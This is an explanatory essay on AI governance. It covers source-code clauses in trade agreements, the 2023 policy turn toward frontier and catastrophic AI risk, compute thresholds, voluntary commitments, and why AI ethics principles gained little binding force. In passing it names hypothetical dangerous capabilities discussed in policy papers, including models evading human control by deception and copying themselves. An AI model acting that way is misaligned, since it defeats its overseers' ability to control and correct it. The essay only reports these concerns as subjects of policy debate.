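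Defenders think the existing exceptions are enough. In the Hinrich Foundation's *Why does the US hate digital trade?*, the trade analyst Sam Lowe argues that the USMCA clause stops governments from demanding code arbitrarily but leaves regulators and enforcement agencies many legitimate grounds for access. Governments can also rely on wider exceptions, such as those for national security. Lowe adds that without such a ban, American companies would have a weaker case if China demanded their code.

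The drafting of the EU's AI Act is evidence that trade policy can influence audit rules before any tribunal is involved. In April 2021 the Commission's trade department asked colleagues to remove references to "full" access to source code from the draft, according to a Euractiv report that Lowe quotes. Lowe thinks the request improved the draft by making it more focused. The Commission later refused to release parts of four documents about the Act. It argued that disclosure could affect its trade negotiations, including those at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The refusal led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman (2024), which records that the Commission granted wider access in September 2024.

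The final Act still lets authorities see the code of a high-risk system if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Trade officials tried to narrow this access but did not prevent it. The critics' case is strongest against the USMCA's wording, which clearly permits an investigation after complaints but makes it hard to require routine outside audits.

### The American withdrawal at the WTO

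About 90 WTO members were negotiating rules on electronic commerce in 2023, and the United States had proposed clauses on data flows, server location and source code. It withdrew support for these clauses at a session in Geneva in late October. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2023) said that many countries were reviewing their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space" for those debates.

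Reuters reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted stricter rules for large technology companies, applauded the decision, while her fellow Democrat Ron Wyden thought it contradicted Congress's instructions to the trade office. The industry association CCIA (2023) called it a retreat from American leadership. Lowe dismissed the official reason, arguing that the United States could already regulate much as it liked and had not done so because of disagreement at home. But a government that has not yet decided how to regulate AI has a good reason to avoid new treaty limits on its choices.

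The withdrawal changed the US negotiating position but no existing treaty. The USMCA clauses still bound the United States, as did similar ones in its 2019 digital trade agreement with Japan. The WTO talks produced a text in July 2024 with no binding rules on data flows or source code.

Governments elsewhere have continued to negotiate source-code bans. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* criticises the ban in the India–EU agreement for its narrow exceptions, and contrasts it with India's agreement with Britain, which explicitly leaves room for algorithmic accountability. In May 2026 the European Parliament called for trade agreements to preserve the technical access that regulators need to enforce the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*. By contrast, *USMCA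 Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, lists the protection of source code and algorithms among the most important commitments in USMCA's digital chapter, and counts the exemption for government procurement as a flaw.

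## The turn to frontier and catastrophic risk in 2023

Before 2023, officials seldom discussed catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on a very large scale, or the extreme case of human extinction. The Asilomar principles had called for planning against both in 2017, but few later ethics documents treated either as a serious concern. That changed in the eleven months between OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the opening of the British summit on 1 November 2023.

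### From ChatGPT to the Security Council

ChatGPT could draft letters, summarise contracts and write computer code. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users and had grown faster than any previous app, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). On 14 March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and reported that it scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10% for its predecessor.

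The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but no leading laboratory paused.

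In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer whose start-up Google bought in 2013, announced that he was leaving the company. He called some of the dangers of chatbots "quite scary" and thought they might soon be more intelligent than people, according to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. He also said that, at 75, it was time for him to retire.

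Hinton then signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released it on 30 May. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI laboratories. No leader of Meta signed. The three laboratory heads had not signed the pause letter, which would have stopped their own work. The new statement was easier to sign because it contained no specific demands.

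On 18 July the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI, called by Britain. Guterres (2023) said in the *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* that he was "shocked and impressed" by generative AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments should not leave the technology solely to companies. Zeng Yi, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, asked for near-term and long-term strategies to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, as Glenn recounts in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (2023). Concern about extinction therefore extended beyond American and British laboratories. The Council took no decision, but that October Guterres appointed the UN's advisory body on AI.

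### What "frontier AI" means

Officials and companies increasingly called the systems that worried them "frontier AI". Jack Stilgoe, a British researcher on responsible innovation, complained that OpenAI had coined the phrase. The Making Science Public blog post *Frontier AI* (2023) traced the term through news and academic databases and found uses from 2018, several of them Chinese. In those early uses it meant advanced AI, without any suggestion of danger.

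*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) introduced the sense of "frontier" that implies danger. It defined frontier models as very capable foundation models whose abilities could prove dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out devastating cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

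The argument for regulating such models starts with the risk that they acquire dangerous abilities nobody designed. A model trained to predict text may learn enough chemistry to help make a nerve agent, and the company's testers may miss this. After release, users may find ways round the safeguards. If someone steals or publishes the model's parameters, the company can no longer withdraw it. Rules that apply only when somebody uses the model for harm would come too late, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to intervene during development. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to regulators, and some means of enforcement, possibly a licence. Before release, developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and let outside experts examine it.

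This moved attention from how AI is used to the models themselves. Software that scores loan applicants could discriminate against thousands of people without counting as frontier AI. A program built only to find toxic molecules would also fall outside the definition because its purpose is too narrow. Anderljung and colleagues thought other laws should cover such a program.

The definition of frontier AI depends on what a model *could* do. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in July 2023 that no broadly capable model appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and that the definition was not precise enough for a law. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in a few companies, and that regulators who relied on those companies for expertise might come to favour them. Still, the term caught on. According to the European University Institute, the officials behind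 that autumn's international initiatives stressed that frontier AI was bringing humankind to a historical turning point.

### Britain in March and in October

Britain's position changed in seven months. The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways to contest decisions. Existing regulators would apply them to the uses of AI in their own fields, without new legislation at first. The government considered specific regulatory action on foundation models "premature".

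The white paper did mention existential risk from artificial general intelligence, as an example of the unlikely but serious dangers that a central team should monitor. It also suggested that developers might one day have to report models above a certain size, because officials can measure computing power more easily than data or talent.

In April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to build Britain's own capabilities and spread the use of reliable models. In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit, and the government refocused the taskforce on safety under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak spent much of his speech on 26 October, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

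| | White paper, March 2023 | Sunak's speech, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks | An example in a box on risk assessment | A main subject, with a published assessment by the intelligence services |
| Testing of models | Encourage companies to use technical standards and assurance tools | A state AI Safety Institute to test new models |
| International aim | Make British rules compatible with other countries' | A summit, a joint statement on risks and a panel of experts |
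| New legislation | None at first | No "rush to regulate" |

Sunak called loss of control an unlikely, extreme case and told people not to lose sleep over it. He argued that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but also asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The new institute was his answer to both problems, but it could test models only if companies agreed, since no law required them to. Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public of grave dangers and then declined to regulate.

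In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) attributes the change to a sense of crisis. Cheung argues that the release of generative AI models led to widespread talk of existential threats, which framed AI as a danger to the interests of all humanity, and that the British government shifted its approach in response. Cheung treats agenda-setting as a distinct form of power over digital policy, because whoever defines the threat influences which remedies seem reasonable.

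Britain's AI agenda and institutions changed between March and October 2023, as Cheung argues, but its domestic regulation changed much less. A company building a large model in London had no more legal duties towards the public in October than in March. The Institute for Government (2023) pointed out that Britain was active abroad on future risks while regulating lightly at home.

### The White House commitments and the G7 code

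On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House, including to test new models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased models from theft, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and publish their systems' limitations. Eight more companies joined in September. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already available, and none specified what test result should stop a release. They set up no inspector or penalty, though the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, might have pursued a company that publicly broke its word.

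Japan chaired the G7 again in 2023, after the other members' ministers had left its AI principles out of their declaration in 2016. The leaders met in Hiroshima in May and started the Hiroshima AI Process, which took over the code that the EU and the United States had planned to write together. On 30 October they published eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code covers many of the same topics as the White House commitments. It also lists particular dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, and calls for developers to address bias and threats to democratic values.

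President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day. It directed federal agencies to work on frontier models as well as discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. Unlike the other two texts, it led to a legal duty for some companies. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from developers of the largest models.

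| | White House commitments | G7 code | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Seven companies, later fifteen | Any organisation developing advanced AI | Federal agencies and, through them, developers |
| Typical measure | Test models before release | Test models and reduce the risks found | Report training plans, security measures and test results |
| Outside check | None | None at first | The Commerce Department receives the reports |
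| Legal force | None | None | Binding reporting duty |

The order gave the government information it could use to decide whether to do more, but it did not require a licence or set a level of danger at which a developer had to stop.

### The reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The reporting duty applied to models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition, the order used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and set the limit at 10²⁶. A rule of thumb gives a good estimate for large language models:

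training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training text, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the model takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³, operations. The threshold is about 317 times as high. A developer would reach it by training a model with a trillion parameters on roughly 17 trillion tokens.

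| | Operations | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| US threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | About one third |
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1 |
| EU threshold for presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About 32 times |
| General US threshold | 10²⁶ | About 317 times |

Ritchie and colleagues describe the duty as covering systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. They report that compute for the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that started from GPT-3 in 2020 would pass the threshold a little over four years later.

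Anderljung and colleagues had used 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold in July. They noted in its favour that developers can calculate the figure before training, and that anyone who reaches it can afford to comply, since the computing alone would cost around $100 million or more. A university laboratory would almost never come near it. But the amount of computing measures danger only indirectly. As methods become more efficient, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to catch. Someone could also take a freely available model from just below the threshold and train it further.

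### Why governments changed course

The new models best explain the timing. Governments in Washington, London, Brussels and the other G7 capitals all turned to the subject within a year of ChatGPT's release, and EU lawmakers were adding duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act. Guterres's remark about being shocked is direct evidence from one leader. But capability alone was not enough. The British white paper came out fifteen days after GPT-4 and still called regulation of foundation models premature, although the government had probably settled most of the text by then. Officials were reacting to what the next models might do, and no one had shown that the models of 2023 were catastrophically dangerous.

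Warnings from respected scientists gave politicians a reason to take that possibility seriously. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full in the October speech. But similar warnings from famous people had little effect before 2023. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee still concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". In 2023 the warnings came from people who had built the technology, and the public could try a chatbot for itself.

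Sunak also gave weight to warnings from the biggest developers. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met him, discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Sunak announced one the following month. That July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. Stilgoe concluded that the government had let the industry set the agenda. Companies clearly had access, and the British and G7 outcomes suited them because the companies kept control over their own testing. It is harder to show that they invented the concern, which independent scientists shared. Lobbying probably did more to keep the measures voluntary than to put catastrophic risk on the agenda.

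The best evidence suggests that the content of the policies came from researchers who had worked on these risks for years. Making Science Public shows that the British government's September definition of frontier AI closely follows one that three of the July paper's contributors had published in a blog post. The figure of 10²⁶ was also in print before it appeared in Biden's order, although officials could have chosen such a round number themselves. In August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) published a briefing paper that urged the British government to act on AI risks. Two of its five authors, Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, had also contributed to the July paper.

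Researchers and companies also overlapped. About a third of the 24 people listed on the July paper gave an affiliation with an AI developer, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper therefore supports both explanations, and its text alone doesn't show who persuaded whom. Ritchie and colleagues are not neutral either, since their history comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a lead author of the July paper.

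Britain's ambition is the easiest motive to document. The white paper promised to make the country an "AI superpower" and to lead the international conversation. In June Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The idea of a summit predated the alarm. The Lords committee had suggested holding one on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019. Outside the EU, Britain could no longer help write the rules for a market of 27 countries, and hosting a summit was a relatively easy way to gain influence. Britain's ambition explains why the meeting took place at Bletchley Park and why a prime minister attached so much importance to it, but it does not explain the American order or the G7 code.

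### The dispute over distraction

Many researchers thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Noel Sharkey, a British professor of AI and robotics, said there was no evidence of an existential threat and pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, job interviews and airport security. He said that looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems".

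The pause letter provoked the same objection. Its first footnote cites a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. The four publicly rejected the letter, arguing that it described hypothetical powers of AI while companies were already exploiting workers and concentrating power. Other critics doubted the companies' sincerity. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, repeats a question from Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who asked why developers don't pause if they think the technology is so harmful. Cheung is more worried about what generative AI does to journalism, culture and public debate, and wants regulators to address these problems even though extinction makes better headlines.

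The other side replied that governments could deal with both. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the harm people were already experiencing, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently tackle the risks of current systems. Such assurances are easy to give, so evidence of what happened to public concern and policy is more useful.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effect on the public in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then rated how concerned they were about different risks. If the critics were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have worried less about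 bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them much more. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

These results are good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't make the public forget about discrimination. They are weaker evidence about governments, because ministers have limited budgets and a summit has only two days, while survey participants can worry more about every risk at once. Experiments with headlines also measure brief effects, whereas some critics feared the effects of months of one-sided coverage.

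The policies of 2023 only partly support the critics' complaint that frontier risk crowded out other concerns. Biden's order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers at length. The £100 million that the British government moved to safety had been meant for building and spreading foundation models, not for work on bias. The complaint fits the Bletchley summit better. The government built the agenda around frontier AI, and Stilgoe and others had to hold a separate event the day before to discuss policing, workers' rights, education and the climate.

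In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane makes a broader criticism of the Hiroshima process, the British summit and related OECD work, judging them by the standards of Responsible Innovation, which holds that the public should help decide what a technology is for. On that view, officials who discuss only how to control the risks, whether near or distant, have already accepted the companies' choice of what to build.

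### Voluntary commitments again

The subject of AI governance changed far more in 2023 than its legal form did. The White House commitments, the G7 code and the declaration that 29 signatories endorsed at Bletchley created no legal duties, and a company could still decide for itself whether its tests were good enough. These documents were more specific than the principles of 2019, though, and the G7 code addressed a smaller group, the developers of advanced systems.

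The American order was the main exception, but President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule for quarterly reports but never completed it. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, whereas the EU would have to amend the AI Act to remove its threshold.

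The other instruments survived in weaker or slower forms. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report voluntarily to the OECD on how they follow the G7 code. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests models. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but has not passed them. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with starting the first high-level international process on advanced AI, and describes a later shift in British policy with consequences for safety worldwide.

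Governments' attitudes had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) treats that summit as the point when international discussion turned from safety to faster innovation. In late 2026 frontier risk is again prominent on governments' agendas, and Fortune (2026) reports growing alarm among political leaders. However, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that international AI governance is at risk of failure and may need a crisis to advance.

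## Why the principles had little binding effect

Most of the AI documents that governments and companies issued before November 2023 created no legal duties, and this pattern continued afterwards. Golpayegani and colleagues collected 13 documents that supranational bodies published between 2018 and 2025, and the EU's AI Act was the only regulation among them. The table below compares the main cases on Abbott and colleagues' three scales. The scores are judgements, and the table gives the main reason for each.

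| Case | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Low: a political promise to try | Low: "where feasible and useful" (but the definition of AI is fairly exact) | Low: staff collect governments' own reports |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Low: voluntary, apart from a duty to report | Medium: detailed in places, key terms undefined | Low: nobody can rule on a breach |
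| Eleven principles on autonomous weapons | Low: they leave the result of later talks open | Low: human involvement "may take various forms" | None |
| EU AI Act | High: fines for companies | Medium: standards and courts must settle words such as "effectively" | High: national authorities, the Commission and courts |
| Chinese rules on algorithms | High: fines and suspended services | Medium: exact filing deadlines, vague content rules | Low: the regulator that led the drafting also applies them |
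| US chip controls | High: fines and prison | High: numerical thresholds | Low: one agency writes, interprets and enforces them |
| AI articles in trade agreements | Low: states "shall endeavour" | Low: no particular measure required | Medium: arbitration is possible in theory |
| Source-code clause in the USMCA | High: a treaty duty | Fairly high: some disputed terms | High: a panel, then loss of trade benefits |
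| White House commitments and G7 code, 2023 | None | Medium: tests named, but no pass mark | None |

The European, Chinese and American rules came from authorities that already had legal power over the companies, so the companies did not have to consent. The rules also specified who had to act and what would happen if they didn't. Delegation mattered less, since a government that can fine a company does not need a neutral third party to do it. The USMCA clause does depend on governments' consent, but they gave it as part of a larger trade deal, and the clause restrains regulators rather than AI developers.

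### Testing the explanations

Vague wording, which critics often blame, makes a text easier to accept and harder to violate, but it doesn't determine whether the text has legal force. China's rules require companies to promote "positive energy", and they are binding despite this vague phrase because a regulator decides what it means. Singapore's 2019 framework gives companies detailed advice that they are free to ignore. Vagueness weakens a text most when nobody has the authority to decide what the words mean.

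Every non-binding case in the table lacked an enforcer, but giving that as the reason comes close to restating the problem. Governments could have appointed one. The OECD's Council, for example, could have adopted a binding decision instead of a recommendation.

The consensus rule explains much about the weapons talks, where Russia could block a treaty that many states wanted, but little about the White House commitments, which needed no agreement between states. Rivalry with China can't account for the OECD's choice, because China had no part in it, and the same rivalry led to the chip controls, the most precise binding rule of the period.

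Uncertainty about the technology made rules hard to write, but it is a better reason to make rules easy to amend than to have none. The OECD had to rewrite its definition of AI after four years, and the EU's 2021 draft had no specific rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The US Commerce Department faced the same difficulty with chips, but it issued a rule and revised it after Nvidia found a way around the first version.

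Another explanation is that many of those who wrote the principles had an interest in avoiding law. This is the charge of ethics washing, which Metzinger made against the EU's expert group. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) judges the charge by whether an organisation acts on the ethics it advertises, because outsiders can check conduct but only guess at motives. One example is an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 to help apply its AI principles. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year, and Google's engineers could ignore their advice. Google dissolved the council after nine days of protest over its membership. The paper suggests that an ethics office has power inside an organisation if removing it would seriously disrupt other departments' work, a test Google's council would have failed even if it had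 survived.

Corporate self-interest explains some cases much better than others. The companies that made the White House commitments intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues, so a promise that required little of them also gave Congress a reason to wait. In Europe, industry helped soften the guidelines, but the Commission still proposed a law two years later. Companies did not write the weapons principles, and in that case it was the governments building the weapons that had an interest in avoiding law.

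The explanation that fits most cases is that the governments involved wanted only principles. Several made this clear beforehand, so the conclusion doesn't rest on the weak texts they produced. Japan proposed a "non-binding" framework in 2016. The United States joined the Global Partnership on AI after making sure that it would not set standards or make policy, and Rishi Sunak promised no "rush to regulate" before the Bletchley summit. UNESCO's experts asked for an international legal framework, but governments left it out of the text they adopted. The vague wording and lack of enforcers resulted mostly from this preference. The main exception is the weapons talks, where the states that wanted binding rules could not overrule those that didn't.

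### The comparison with medicine

Even without legal force, principles might have changed how people built AI. Doctors have long worked with principles as general as "do no harm", which suggests that such principles can guide practice. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that they work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer has no equivalent of a patient. The people who build a loan-scoring program, the bank that buys it and the applicants it scores want different things, and the developer's main duty is to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals led to stricter norms, such as the Nuremberg Code after the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research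 rules after the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. AI developers come from many disciplines, share no such history and may never meet the people their systems harm.

Hospitals have tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees that rule on difficult cases. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers had mostly tried them in universities, away from commercial deadlines. A negligent doctor can also be sued or lose the licence to practise, whereas the main professional bodies in computing, the ACM and IEEE, can only expel a member, who can keep working.

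Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as face recognition for the police. He also disputed the idea that agreement on principles was an achievement in itself, arguing that words like "fairness" hide political disagreements that emerge only when someone has to apply those words.

The comparison explains why the principles did little to change developers' conduct, but not why states declined to legislate. Mittelstadt wrote that the reliance on principles could still count as a success if AI ethics led to a unified legal framework with clear duties to users and data subjects. The AI Act meets that condition only in part, because it gives companies duties and people some rights but does not require developers to put users' interests first.

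### Are principles useless?

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define a word like "sustainability" to suit a product it has already designed. They are isolated because they come from an industry and an education system that mostly neglect ethics. In one study Munn cites, people at five companies developing AI all agreed that ethics was important but said their own development work took no account of it. The principles are toothless because there is no penalty for breaking them.

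Munn also calls the principles dangerous because they absorb money and expertise that could go to better work. That work includes broader efforts, such as consulting the communities that AI harms most, and narrower ones, such as auditing systems and documenting their training data, with fines or bans to enforce them.

Defenders reply that this describes only the worst guidelines. Some newer ones list dozens of specific requirements, including the audits and documentation that Munn recommends. A general word like "fairness" can also be useful when no single rule fits every case. The dispute over the COMPAS risk scores showed that a tool often cannot satisfy two reasonable measures of fairness at once. A guideline may therefore do better to make developers choose one and explain the choice.

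Another reply is that principles shape a profession's culture, which helps laws work. A doctor who believes that patients should decide for themselves will explain an operation properly, while one who doesn't may only collect a signature. This is plausible, but it depends on people absorbing the principles, and Munn cites evidence that developers had not. The claim about wasted resources is weaker. It assumes that money not spent on principles would have gone to audits, and many of the same people worked on both.

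### Evidence on conduct

Mittelstadt and Munn both cite an experiment on software developers. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM's code of ethics and showed them a short version. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, most based on real questions from programmers, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

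Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the choices of students or professionals on any of the 11 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a developer could copy data to a personal drive to continue working at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to copy the data, compared with six of the 56 who hadn't.

The experiment measured what people said they would do, and with so few participants it could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the result shows only that the code added nothing detectable to a general appeal to ethics. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal over Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, and none of them would have written similar software, whereas other students were more willing to. A remembered scandal may influence people more than a list of duties,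 though these students may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis from outside computing which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then looked for public evidence that 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first companies, scored lowest, with 13%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting their models' parameters from theft.

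A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything, and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. Nor do high scores prove that the commitments worked, since the companies might have done the same things anyway. The commitments were so loosely worded that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements.

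At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced how the published frameworks changed from one version to the next. Of about 300 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to slightly under half of all changes when the 173 new commitments the companies added are included. Where companies published their own accounts of revisions, they failed to identify 64% of the changes clearly. The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models did much of the coding of the changes and no second person checked it independently.

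Some of the principles' vocabulary has reached everyday programming. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 files in which software developers give instructions to AI coding agents, and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of them. Most concerned accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability, which are close to the most common subjects of the principles documents. But the statements mainly dealt with the developers' colleagues and contributors rather than the public, and the study did not test whether the agents follow the statements.

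### Two pledges withdrawn

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Dozens resigned the next month. On 7 June Google published AI principles that ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

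Google removed that pledge in February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI*, posted the same month, described a global competition for leadership in AI. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and promotes growth. Google had made the pledge under pressure from its staff, but it did not need their consent to drop it.

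Anthropic's pledge was more specific. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied stricter safeguards to particular levels of dangerous capability. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this policy with a version that separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The new safety goals are public targets, and the company will grade its own progress towards them.

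Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models had come out. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

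Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The company would reply that it had always called the policy a living document and had explained the change openly. It did explain the main change at length, but Zhu counts 27 other significant changes in that revision that its explanation did not mention, even in general terms.

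Anthropic's reasons are serious, but they are better arguments for regulation than for voluntary pledges. A promise to pause is valuable only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business, and pausing hurts most when rivals are close behind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the same point about voluntary commitments in general. Safety costs money, so a rival can gain by spending less on it, which pushes every company to weaken its promises.

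Governments also withdraw binding rules, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's executive order on AI. But Google and Anthropic could each withdraw a voluntary commitment on their own, whereas even postponing part of the AI Act required EU lawmakers to agree.

### The case for principles

The best argument for the principles is that they contributed to later laws. EU lawmakers took their definition of AI from the OECD, and most of the expert group's seven requirements reappeared in the AI Act as duties for high-risk systems. Company policies later had a similar influence. Anthropic says frameworks like its own helped inform California's law on frontier AI, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Anthropic has an interest in that account, but GovAI, a research centre, also describes the frameworks as a foundation for these rules.

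Soft law was also faster and reached more states. The OECD agreed its Recommendation in a year, while the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force and the Council of Europe took five years to agree its treaty. The 193 states that accepted UNESCO's text included China, which would be very unlikely to have signed a treaty against mass surveillance. But states agreed to the principles quickly and in large numbers partly because they were committing to so little, so speed and wide membership are advantages only if something stronger followed.

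Stronger rules followed in Europe, but that doesn't show that the principles caused them. Lawmakers would have needed a definition of AI anyway and could have written their own. The EU also had other reasons to legislate, such as preventing its single market from fragmenting. China's binding rules don't seem to have come from its 2019 principles either.

Comparing similar countries would provide better evidence. If states that adhered to the OECD Recommendation passed AI laws sooner than equally rich states with similar industries that did not, that would suggest the principles were a cause. Researchers would have to account for the fact that governments already planning a law may have been more willing to adhere. Drafting records could also help if they showed that officials dropped their opposition to a legal duty because their government had endorsed the principle behind it. Shared wording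 between the principles and a law would be weaker evidence, since drafters often borrow language for a law they have already decided to write.

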